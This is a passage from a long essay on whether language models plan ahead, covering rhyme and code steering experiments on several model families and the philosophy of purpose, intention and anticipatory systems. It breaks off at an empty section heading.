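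Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models, including the smallest. They asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and steered the model from one answer toward the other before it began to reply. The article shifted toward the one that fit the new answer. However, their steering direction was the average difference between two sets of questions, so it could carry information about the article as well as the noun, and they had no control like Hanna and Ameisen's to separate the two.

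### Fetching the rhyme near the end

A model that can look one word ahead may not be able to arrange a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted. They traced the successful rhymes in the larger models to the mechanism described earlier, a late look back at the first rhyme word, which is mostly improvisation. Features that mark the approaching end of a line become active a few words before the end and trigger this look back.

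The researchers tested this account by changing these features. Boosting them early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them reduced rhyming below 20% on couplets these models had originally rhymed.

This procedure still includes some forward planning, because the rhyme features are active at the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them there and strengthened the rhyme features of another couplet, about 40% of the new lines in the larger models ended on the new rhyme. The words before the rhyme also diverged from the original line sooner than they would from random sampling alone.

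Steering can change a line without making it fit the new rhyme better, so the researchers tested the fit. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had been fitted to the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both.

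The researchers found hints of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote the phrase leading up to it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers used such features to steer models as they continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl saw a cat without steering and saw it "in the night" with steering. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the chosen word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase before it.

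### Regrowing the last word

Maar and colleagues studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including both base models and versions trained further to follow instructions. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they collected 105 first lines, using 85 to calculate average activations and keeping 20 for testing. They steered the models with the difference between two rhyme families' average activations, multiplied by 1.5, at either the last word of the first line or the line break.

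In most models, couplets steered toward a new rhyme ended on it about as often as unsteered couplets ended on the correct rhyme. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Their main evidence of backward planning is the *regeneration test*. They delete the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then have the model supply a new last word. The model then has no indication that it is writing verse or which sound to use. If it still tends to choose a word from the original rhyme family, the remaining words must make that family more likely. For comparison, the researchers measured how often words from the other families appeared by chance.

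All the models scored above chance. They regenerated the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they regenerated the original rhyme from unsteered lines, so steering seems to have changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters upward.

### One couplet under both tests

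The two studies could both be right about what they measured. For example, suppose a model reads "She walked along the quiet shore" and adds "and heard the distant ocean roar", but when researchers steer it toward the rhyme "-ight", it writes "and watched the harbour fade from sight".

| | Regeneration test | Context-swap test |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Removed | Kept |
| Steering toward "-ight" | Off | On |
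| Words the model must finish | "and watched the harbour fade from" | Either that, or "and heard the distant ocean" |
| Evidence of fitting | More "-ight" endings than chance | More "-ight" endings after "fade from" than after "ocean" |

In the context-swap test, the model can still retrieve the new sound from the end of the first line, whichever opening it has to finish. A strong push toward "-ight" could produce "night" after "ocean", even if it made little sense there. The words "fade from" might then make a contribution that the test can't detect. In the regeneration test, those words are the only source of the rhyme, so even a small contribution can raise the score.

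The regeneration test can also give a positive result without planning. The unsteered second line mentions the ocean because the first line mentions a shore, and an ocean may well roar. A model could regenerate "roar" because it fits the topic, even if it hadn't planned the rhyme when it wrote "ocean". Comparing with other rhyme families doesn't remove this problem, because words in a family can also share a topic, as "night", "light" and "bright" do in a line about stars. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line stays the same, but the steering direction may encode some of the topic as well as the sound.

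A high regeneration score also does not show how early the fitting began. Only the last word is missing, so a model that retrieved the rhyme just before writing "fade from" would still score highly, even if it had written "and watched the harbour" without regard to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma 2 9B suggests something like this. Two attention heads accounted for much of the steering effect in the lines they examined, and these heads mostly affected the output near the end of the line. In one line, the model chose between "every trick" and "sun and rain" only after writing "And stood for years, enduring".

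Hanna and Ameisen also switched steering off, restored the first line, and had models finish the steered openings. The models used the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original openings. This could mean that the original openings suited the original rhyme better, but the second figure is inflated because the researchers included only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly.

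The interventions also differed in strength. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with a rule that missed many of them, while Maar and colleagues moved the whole activation along an average difference. The first method could more easily have left part of the old rhyme in place. Hanna and Ameisen's choice of Qwen models also matters, because those models are relatively weak at rhyme. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 3 rhymed slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

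I therefore read "universal" narrowly. The regeneration results suggest that the words before a rhyme usually carry some information about it, even in small models. They don't show that these models generally choose a target before the line begins and arrange the whole line to suit it.

It is also unclear how specific the target is. Maar and colleagues tried steering the models between the rhyming words "night" and "light" at the line break. This changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families could. The larger effect suggests that the line break in Gemma 3 27B can carry information about more than a sound. But the experiment used only one test line, and the steering direction might have encoded a difference in topic rather than a chosen word.

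### Planning and improvisation in code

Code gives a model more reason to prepare for later words, because an early symbol can determine whether a later instruction is possible. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a way of telling planning from improvisation that applies to both code and verse. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do. A planning feature must meet two criteria:

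1. It promotes a particular later token.
2. Suppressing it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later one from the output.

If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they count it as improvisation.

They first tried the "grab it" couplet on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final step. This agrees with Jacopin, who found no rhyme plan at the line break in a model of the same size.

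The same model sometimes appeared to plan when writing code. Asked to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, it gave a solution that included `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 refers to the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature promoting "1" was already active at "sorted", before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket after "marks" and the program failed its tests. The model therefore seems to have written the comma to make room for the instruction that contains the 1.

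In this case, the second criterion adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppressing any feature that supports the comma would remove both the comma and the "1", because there is no place for the "1" once the model has closed the bracket. Only the first criterion connects the feature to the "1" in particular.

Another of their examples has a more serious problem. The task begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the researchers trace a plan for the 2 in the correct formula back to the word "find". Each token in this model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at "find" would be the same whatever words came next, and they can't contain a plan for the tetrahedral number formula. The feature at "find" meets both criteria and may influence the solution, but that isn't enough to make it a plan for that solution.

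Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In some ambiguous cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might just have been attending to it. In others, suppressing the features produced nonsense. The model's base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The researchers found signs of planning in the base model too, sometimes toward the wrong token, and concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. This result is tentative because there were so few tasks and the criteria can mislabel a feature.

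### What changes with size

Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models are clearly better at fitting a word to the one that follows. The behavioral results for "an" and "is" show this without any interpretation of features. Hanna and Ameisen also found that forward planning improves before backward planning. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that next-word training may do little to encourage it.

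Maar and colleagues found that planning scores generally rise with model size and with instruction tuning. Part of this rise may reflect better rhyming, because their measures all correlate with how often a model rhymes. The differences between model sizes were much smaller when they measured how early in the line steering first changed the model's predictions. Larger models don't seem to begin adapting the line much earlier, even though they finish it better.

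Parameter count alone is a poor guide when comparing model families. When Ma and Rui patched the first rhyme word in every layer, the share of redirected lines rose steadily with size in Qwen3, from 1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 63% at 14 billion. In Llama 3 it was already 59% at 1 billion and 87% at 3 billion, then fell slightly in larger models. These figures measure how well a model follows a rhyme rather than how it plans one, but a model that can't follow a rhyme will do badly on any test of planning in verse.

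Differences in the researchers' tools can also look like differences between models. Jacopin found that the strength of his steering results depended more on the transcoder than on the model. He also notes that steering directions made from average differences were almost 30 times as long in a Gemma model as in a small Llama model, so multiplying them all by 1.5 disturbs the models by very different amounts. This may matter less than it sounds, because a longer direction can reflect larger activations. The mismatch weakens comparisons between steered models, but not the result that unsteered lines regenerate their rhymes above chance in all 23 models.

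These studies support the view that models gradually get better at fitting their words to what comes next as they get larger, but they don't show that planning begins at a particular size. In the open models, the clearest cases span only a word or a short phrase. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewritten lines suggest a longer span, but neither group ran its test on Haiku, so how much of that difference is due to size is unknown.

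## Whether a represented future is just an earlier cause

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", one explanation of the words "like a" mentions a word that the model has not yet written: it wrote "like a" in order to end on "rabbit". Another mentions only the model's state at the line break, which researchers altered and found to affect those words. It is tempting to conclude that the second explanation replaces the first. The reasoning runs as follows:

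1. A cause comes before its effects.
2. The word "rabbit" comes after "like a", and the model might never have written it.
3. So the written word "rabbit" did not cause the model to write "like a".
4. The state at the line break came before "like a" and did help to cause it.
5. So "like a" has an ordinary earlier cause, and there is nothing purposive about it.

The first premise is usually a general belief about nature, but in a language model it also follows from the design. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so nothing the model writes after "like a" can change the activations that produced those words. If someone stops the program right after "like a", the model never writes "rabbit", but the explanation of "like a" stays the same.

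The fourth premise is an experimental claim, and it holds only for some networks. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in many models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. In the others, the earlier cause of the rhyme must be elsewhere, probably at the first rhyme word. For Haiku the premise is reasonable, though the evidence about "like a" comes from one couplet.

The state at the line break also helps cause "rabbit" itself. This makes it a common cause of the ending and the words before it, which explains how the middle of the line can suit the ending without the ending influencing it.

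The problem is step 5, which follows from the other steps only if explaining something by its goal requires treating the goal as a cause, or if nothing with an earlier cause can have a purpose. The traveller who left early to catch the train also acted because of an earlier thought of the train. If the argument rules out purpose in the couplet, it also rules out purpose in her departure. Some philosophers accept this result, but they need a reason other than the order of events.

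### The time a state occurs and the time it is about

A newspaper printed on Monday may forecast rain for Thursday, and a reader may buy an umbrella on Tuesday because of it. The forecast exists on Monday and is about Thursday. Only the first of these dates matters for what it can cause. If $t_c(s)$ is the time at which a state $s$ occurs and $t_r(s)$ is the time of the event it represents, then

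$$s_1 \text{ causes } s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; t_c(s_1) < t_c(s_2)$$

and nothing follows about the order of $t_r(s_1)$ and $t_r(s_2)$.

This explains how the chess head L12H12 can move information "backward in time", as Jenner and colleagues describe it. The square of the third move matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the square of the first move dominates after layer 12, as one would expect if a head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's. The computation still runs forward through the layers, even though it goes from a later move to an earlier one. Other heads in the same pass seem to work out what the third move would lead to, so their computation follows the order of the moves. In Sokoban, routes grow from both ends, so both orders appear there too.

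| Process | Order of computing | Order of the events represented |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 in chess | Earlier layer to later | Third move to first |
| Heads that follow a piece's movement | Earlier layer to later | Third move to its consequences |
| Sokoban route growing from a box | Earlier tick to later | First push to later ones |
| Sokoban route growing from a marked square | Earlier tick to later | Last push to earlier ones |

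The network may represent the time of a future move less precisely than labels such as "the third move" suggest. Researchers take these labels from a puzzle's recorded solution. Cruz found that L12H12 responds to certain patterns of squares whether they occur in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so the network may represent one move as depending on another without representing how many turns away it is. The Sokoban plan also leaves out when each push will happen. A represented future can therefore lack a specific time, unlike a traveller's thought of the 8:15 train.

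### Goals that do not exist

An explanation that requires its goal to exist has a further difficulty. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Wiener and two colleagues, defined purposeful behaviour partly by a relation in time or space to another object or event. This works for a missile chasing an aircraft, but not obviously for a cat waiting at an empty mousehole, because there is no mouse for its behaviour to be related to. Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), and it also applies to a person looking for buried treasure on an island that has none.

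If the cat has an internal state that stands for a mouse, the difficulty goes away. A state can stand for something that doesn't exist, just as a map can show a bridge that was never built. For example, the chess network represented checkmates that it never played, and the Sokoban network represented routes for boxes on boards with no agent to push the boxes. Researchers could examine these states even though the events never happened.

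But to explain what makes a mouse the cat's goal, this answer still needs an account of what makes the state stand for a mouse. In a network, experimenters can at least test what a state stands for by replacing it and watching what changes, though the results can leave the question unsettled. For example, researchers counted the Haiku line ending in "hare" as a success for the injected "rabbit", which is right if the state stood for the animal but not if it stood for the word.

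### Purpose as a kind of causation

One response to the argument is to accept that the cause is earlier and say that purpose is a kind of causation. To act for an end is to be moved by a state that represents that end. Alston (1986) describes how this reading begins by rephrasing explanations that seem to refer to a future goal. "In order to catch the train" becomes "because she wanted to catch the train and thought that leaving early would let her", which refers only to states she was already in.

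R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) counted the intention to reach a goal among the causes of deliberate action. Plants and simple machines have no intentions, so for them he relied on *plasticity*, which Tugby explains as the ability to reach a goal by different causal paths or under different conditions. Ernest Nagel developed the idea and added *persistence*, the ability to change course when something blocks the way. Even a ball in a bowl meets both conditions, since it returns to the bottom whenever someone nudges it, but few people would say that it is trying to. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that the system's relevant parts be able to vary independently, which the forces on the ball cannot do because the laws of motion fix them together. A steam engine's governor meets this requirement, since its arms could turn at any speed if someone disconnected them from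 the engine. Tugby suggests that one might instead accept the ball as goal-directed to a very small degree.

A network can persist toward a goal without representing it ahead of time. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering models partway through a line and let them finish it, the models often returned to the original rhyme. They compensated for a disturbance, in Nagel's sense, but mostly by using the first line again late in the line they were writing. If persistence is enough for having a goal, the models had the goal of rhyming. If a goal must be a represented end, the rhyme would have to be represented in their activations, and early in the line it may not be.

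Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that reasons have to be causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains that Davidson took a person's reason for acting to consist of a favourable attitude, such as wanting something, and a belief about the action. Someone can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose a man wants exercise and knows that climbing stairs would provide some, but climbs them today only because the lift is broken. For Davidson, exercise was not his reason for climbing them, because his desire and belief did not cause him to climb. *Teleological explanation* (1988) also argues that reasons are causes, on the grounds that many generalisations about how people behave would otherwise make no sense.

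The difference between probing and patching closely resembles Davidson's distinction. Qwen3-32B has a state at the line break that matches the coming rhyme, but that state doesn't cause it to write the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B writes its rhyme partly because of such a state. The comparison covers only the causal half of Davidson's account, since a state that represents a rhyme needn't be anything like wanting one.

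This approach explains how a goal that doesn't exist yet can have effects now, and it gives experimenters something to test. Its weakness is that a state can represent an outcome and still bring it about by accident.

### Doing without ends

An eliminativist accepts the argument and concludes that talk of ends adds nothing. Anyone with Haiku's parameters and the text so far could calculate the probability of "like" to any precision. The calculation would include some numbers that researchers label "rabbit", but it would never use the fact that Haiku writes the line in order to end on that word. If the calculation is complete, "in order to" seems to be at best a convenient summary.

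Nagel came close to this view. Tugby reports that Nagel thought the choice between a teleological and a mechanistic explanation was largely a matter of emphasis, since the first draws attention to where a process ends and the second to the conditions that start it. Nagel still regarded teleological statements as true, whereas an eliminativist would say that they are useful but that no purposes make them true.

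However, the summary is informative. Someone who believes that Haiku fits its line to a word chosen at the line break can roughly predict that the line will turn to something green when researchers replace that word with "green". The full calculation would predict this too, but only one case at a time, and stating what the cases have in common requires sorting the lines by whether they lead up to the stored word. The claim can also fail an experiment, which would hardly be possible if it added nothing. Hanna and Ameisen tested a similar claim about the couplets of open models and found little support for it.

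An eliminativist can reply that this establishes only a pattern, not a purpose. She can say the same about people, whose sense of acting for ends might be mistaken, as any theory about ourselves might be. This position is consistent, but the forward-causation argument doesn't support it over reduction, because both views accept that the cause comes first. They disagree about whether such a cause should be called a purpose.

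### Purposes that are not causes

Other philosophers think that explanations by ends are true and that no account in terms of earlier causes can replace them. Charles Taylor proposed in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that behaviour is teleological when it occurs because the goal requires it. This involves no influence from the future, since the goal already requires the action when the action begins. But Taylor thought that explanation by purpose has to hold at the most basic level. If deeper laws that don't refer to goals produce the same behaviour, it only appears purposive. Trained networks clearly fail this test, because their designers specified every operation of the forward pass and no operation refers to a goal. People may fail it too, if physical laws are enough to explain everything they do.

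G. F. Schueler, in *Reasons and Purposes* (2003), and Scott Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), argue from how we explain what people do. Schueler holds that beliefs and desires explain an action only through the agent's weighing of them, and that this weighing is itself done for a purpose. A list of causes would then leave out what it was supposed to explain. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), Sehon restates his view that we explain behaviour by citing the state of affairs toward which the agent was directing it. He doesn't regard this as a causal claim, so discovering an earlier cause would not undermine the explanation.

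Davidson's stair-climber is the hardest case for teleologists. If a causal connection doesn't determine which of the man's reasons he acted on, something else has to. A teleologist can consider what he would have done in other circumstances, such as whether he would have taken the lift if it had been working. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, a survey of the dispute, concludes that teleologists have difficulty with this kind of hypothetical. In a network, we can see what the answers to such hypotheticals depend on. When researchers change Haiku's internal state at the line break, the next line heads toward a different ending. Someone who says that the line's direction has nothing to do with its causes has to explain why the two change together. Sehon thinks the most basic facts about purposes have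 no further explanation, so on his view this match looks like a coincidence.

Tugby's version avoids the difficulty because it doesn't separate purposes from causes. He bases many cases of goal-directedness on *powers*, real present properties of a thing that point toward some outcome whether or not it occurs. On this view, the state at the line break could be an earlier cause of "like a" and also be directed toward "rabbit", without the second fact reducing to the first. The forward-causation argument has no force against this view. But if every power points toward its outcome, as many interpreters of Aristotle hold, then a dropped glass points toward breaking, though nobody thinks breaking is its goal. So Tugby's view needs a further condition to pick out the purposive cases, and a represented end is an obvious candidate.

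### Rosen's anticipatory systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to define anticipation without letting the future cause the present. His *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012), the second edition of a book he drafted in 1979, first defines a system as strictly anticipatory if its present change of state depends on future circumstances. Scientists had routinely excluded such systems because they would violate causality. Rosen observed that organisms do something similar when they use the predictions of internal models to control what they do now. His revised definition, quoted in FoAM's *Anticipatory Systems*, covers a natural system that contains a predictive model of itself and its environment, and that changes state "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant".

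The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let $x_t$ be the state of the system and its surroundings at time $t$. Strict anticipation would require

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t,\; x_{t+k})$$

for some later time $t+k$. In Rosen's version, a prediction $\hat{x}_{t+k} = M(x_t)$ takes the place of the future state:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t,\; \hat{x}_{t+k}) = F(x_t,\; M(x_t))$$

Because the right-hand side depends only on the present, *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* concludes that such systems do not violate causality. The prediction does not have to be correct, since Rosen was interested in what follows from having a model, good or bad.

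In the equation, $\hat{x}$ is a prediction of the future state, and it is easily confused with the future state itself. The prediction acts on the present, but it is a product of the past and may be wrong. In a preface to the second edition, Rosen's daughter Judith Rosen writes that for living things the future is as powerful a causal force on present behaviour as the past. The equation does not support this claim.

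The equation also shows why behaviour alone can't identify an anticipatory system. $F(x_t, M(x_t))$ is a function of $x_t$, and a system with no model could compute the same function, for example by looking up a stored response to each $x_t$. Whether a network is anticipatory in Rosen's sense therefore depends on whether something inside it acts as the model $M$. The table lists the most plausible candidates.

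| Case | What the network predicts | What might serve as the model | What it changes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Its own move two turns ahead | Heads that follow how pieces move | The probability of the present move |
| Sokoban | The agent's later steps and the boxes' later pushes | Weights that extend routes and cancel blocked ones | The agent's next step |
| Rhyme in Haiku | A word that could end the line | Features that combine sound and topic | The words leading up to the ending |

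The Sokoban network fits Rosen's definition best. Bush and colleagues point out that it has no *explicit* model of the game, unlike MuZero, a program that searches for good moves using a learned simulator. But the definition doesn't require the model to be a separate part. The network's map of future moves predicts where the agent will go and where the boxes will go as a result. These two predictions correspond rather well to a model of the system itself and a model of its environment. The network also revises the map three times between moves, so the prediction runs ahead of the game.

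The chess network is a partial fit. Its piece-movement heads encode some of the rules of the game, and blocking them shows that the network's present choice depends on them. But its environment is mainly the opponent, and patching the squares of the opponent's reply had little effect. There is much better evidence that the network predicts its own later move than that it predicts the opponent's.

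The rhyme is the most doubtful case. Researchers have found nothing in Haiku that simulates the coming line, and there is hardly any environment to predict, because the model writes the whole line itself. Unlike a forecast of rain, the state at the line break helps produce the word it represents, so it could equally be called an instruction. Rosen's definition doesn't distinguish predictions from instructions, and it includes systems that act to avoid what they predict. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast anticipates rain without having rain as a goal.

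Mihai Nadin, who wrote an introductory essay for Rosen's volume, would reject all three cases. He argues that machines driven by algorithms can't anticipate, because he regards anticipation as a defining feature of life. If he is right, no experiment could show that a network anticipates. But he excludes machines because of his view of life and computation. Nothing in the idea of acting on a prediction rules them out, and the Sokoban network seems to act on predictions.

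### The right outcome by the wrong route

Davidson also gave the standard counterexample to the idea that acting for a reason is just being caused to act by it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He gets what he wanted, and his wanting it was the cause, but he did not let go in order to get it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson's remedy was to require that the reason cause the action "in the right way".

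Something similar happened in Jacopin's experiments. A state injected at the line break caused the word it stood for, but the word appeared at the start of the next line instead of in the rhyming position, and the rhyme did not change. Across the four combinations of model and transcoder he tested this way, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them.

The comparison with the climber isn't exact, because the climber got what he wanted. If the injected state stood for ending the line on "around", a line that only begins with "around" missed the target. If it stood only for writing the word, the line reached the target in the most direct way. The state may not have stood for a line ending, since Jacopin chose features that directly promote a word.

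A closer parallel comes from the few lines in Gemma 2 2B that did end on the new rhyme. If a line begins with "around" and repeats or echoes it at the end, the injected state may have caused the new rhyme, but only by first putting a stray word into the line. Jacopin's original count, which included such lines, was 38 with steering and 21 without. When he removed lines that ended on the injected word, the counts became 23 and 17. When he counted only lines free of the injected word, they became 0 and 20. He had not planned this recount and describes it as exploratory. Each way of counting reflects a decision about which routes from the state to the rhyme are the right ones.

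Steering in Sokoban raises a similar worry, since the agent might have taken the long path only because the intervention blocked the short one. The agent's decoded plan also changed, which is some evidence that the steering worked through the plan.

For language models, a natural reading of "the right way" is backward planning, in which the state also shapes the words before the target. The definition of planning in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires those words to "license" the target, as "an" licenses "accountant". This excludes a word that simply appears at the start of the line.

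It has to mean more than that the state causes both, however. Let $s$ be the injected state, $w_s$ the words that the model writes under its influence, and $w_0$ the words it would have written otherwise. If the model's new words are a means of reaching the new target, they should make it more likely than the old words do while the state stays the same:

$$P(\text{target} \mid s, w_s) > P(\text{target} \mid s, w_0)$$

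Hanna and Ameisen compared these two probabilities for rhyme and found them about equal. The injected state changed both the rhyme and the words before it, but the new words did not detectably make the new rhyme more likely. Both changes had the same cause, and neither happened for the sake of the other. Someone who saw only that the whole line had changed could easily have mistaken this for planning.

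Words that help might do so by luck, so the relation should also hold when the target changes. For the climber, it doesn't. If he had wanted to lower the man gently to a ledge, and that thought had frightened him just as much, his grip would have slipped in the same way, because the slip depended on his fear and not on what he wanted to do. In Jacopin's experiment, the first word of the line depended on which word he injected, but nothing in the line depended on that word being meant for the end. Haiku does better, since "green" produced a meadow and "rabbit" a moonlit path. But nobody has reported the fixed-words comparison for Haiku, so we don't know how much the meadow helped to bring about "green".

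In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends Davidson's view that attempts to specify the right sort of causal history are hopeless and even harmful, so he would expect any such list of conditions to fail. The inequality above avoids words such as "for" and "in order to", so it is at least the kind of condition a reduction needs. But people still have to choose the target, the alternative words and the range of changes to test, and they do so using what they already know about how a planned rhyme would look. The inequality may be good enough for one network and one kind of target, but it is far from a general definition of acting for an end.

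Davidson held that reasons are causes, but he did not think this required him to define acting for a reason in causal terms. Sehon goes further, rejecting both the proposed solutions to deviance and the leading attempts to reduce purpose to causation, according to *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But the lack of a definition doesn't show that the causes are irrelevant. Löhrer calls the dispute a stalemate, because causal theorists can't say in causal terms what deviance is, while their opponents struggle with hypothetical situations. The two sides are less evenly matched for networks than for people, since a researcher can create the hypothetical situation by changing the network's state and running the program again.

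## When a predicted outcome counts as a goal

A chess player who looks ahead represents her opponent's moves as well as her own. She may expect him to respond to a threat by moving his bishop to safety, and this expectation affects the move she makes now. But the bishop's escape isn't her goal, and she would prefer that he overlook the threat. An internal state can therefore represent a future event and affect present behaviour without that event being a goal.

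### Two uses for one list

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of the difference. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he corrects the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the contents of the basket are wrong.

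Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire or intention, like the shopper's list. Anscombe described a failure to do what one intends as a mistake "of performance", not "of judgment".

By this standard, the chess network's representation of its own later move resembles an intention less than one might expect. The network starts afresh at each new position, so its representation of a rook move two turns away can't produce that move when the time comes. It helps to bring about the rook move only by favouring a first move that makes it possible. The Sokoban network carries its activations forward, and a language model can attend to its earlier ones, so in both a representation can stay available until the outcome it represents is due.

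Language models raise a different difficulty because their predictions also produce text. When a model learns from existing text, the next word is already fixed. If the model gave that word a low probability, training changes the model, not the text, just as the detective changes his list. But when the model writes a couplet, the second line doesn't exist yet, so a prediction has nothing to match. The state for "rabbit" at the line break may be a forecast of how the line will end, but it also helps cause that ending.

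Suppose that $f(w)$ is the word that ends the line when the state at the line break stands for $w$. The forecast is self-fulfilling when

$$f(w) = w$$

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this was true of "rabbit" in the original couplet and of "green" when researchers injected it. Several forecasts would each come true if the model made them, whereas a weather forecaster has only one right answer to find, so accuracy alone can't explain why the model settles on one. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, raises a similar puzzle about a card in a box that has whatever colour you believe it to have. Any belief about its colour would be true, so it is unclear how you could form one. Haiku has other grounds for choosing, because the first line gives it a sound to rhyme with and mentions a carrot.

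### Intention as a self-fulfilling expectation

The philosopher David Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of prediction. He defined it in 1989 as an expectation that makes itself come true (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). The person must hold the expectation because she wants it to come true, and it must represent itself as an expectation of this kind. Holton explains why the desire matters with the example of an insomniac whose belief that he won't fall asleep keeps him awake. He may even realise that this is happening, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he held the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to call it an intention.

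Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, develops the idea with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a robot that narrates its own life. Velleman adds a tendency for the robot to make its life match its story. One of its programs favours going to the supply closet for batteries, and another favours going to the library for a book. If the robot announces that it is going to the library, the added tendency can be enough to make it go there. Either announcement would have come true, so the robot can choose whichever makes the better story, and Velleman regards this as a real decision.

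The planned rhyme resembles the robot's announcement in that "rabbit" and "habit" were both available at the line break, and the prediction that prevailed helped to make itself true. The other parts of Velleman's definition are harder to satisfy, because nobody has found in Haiku a desire for the line to end on "rabbit", or a representation of the forecast *as* self-fulfilling. In later work, Velleman replaced the desire with an aim or disposition that need not belong to the person as a whole. A general tendency to continue a text coherently might count as such a disposition, which would make the planned rhyme a simple sort of intention.

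But this weaker condition counts too many predictions as goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, who calls it "the problem of promiscuity". If people tend to do what they expect themselves to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step should be as strongly moved to trip as to do what she intends. The same problem could arise in a language model. Suppose a text contains many spelling mistakes, and a model continuing it predicts more. The prediction helps to produce the mistakes, and they make the text more consistent, but we wouldn't normally conclude that the model was trying to misspell words. So a self-fulfilling prediction needs some further feature to count as a goal.

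### Describing and directing at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations have both directions of fit, descriptive and directive. For example, when a hen finds food, she calls her chicks to it. The call is directive because its function is to make the chicks come and eat, and descriptive because it can serve that function properly only if there is food where she is calling. Millikan thinks the chicks respond without first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. She considers such representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, which require some capacity for inference to combine.

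The hen's call has two different contents, one about where the food is and the other about what the chicks should do. Millikan suggests that human intentions are a special case in which the two contents are the same. Someone who intends to travel on Friday has a representation that guides her toward doing so. She also needs to take the journey into account when she makes other plans, and storing the same information again as a belief would be wasteful. So one representation might both direct the journey and describe it as settled.

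This fits backward planning surprisingly well. In Haiku, the state at the line break raises the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line, which is a directive role. It also raises the probability of "like a" earlier in the line, which fits only if a suitable noun follows. The network may therefore be relying on "rabbit" as a settled fact about the line while also helping to produce it. If a model only planned forward, we would have no reason to attribute the descriptive role, because nothing in the line would rely on the coming word. The evidence for the descriptive role is therefore thin, and the state might also promote "like a" and "rabbit" separately, without one relying on the other.

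Millikan's account requires less than Velleman's, because a state can direct behaviour without any desire behind it. But Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that theories such as Millikan's, which explain what a state represents by its function, imply that every representation both describes and directs. If so, having both roles wouldn't distinguish a planned rhyme from a chess player's expectation of her opponent's reply. Millikan also defines both roles by functions, which depend on a state's history, so what the state does on one occasion can't establish either role by itself.

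### Blocking the route

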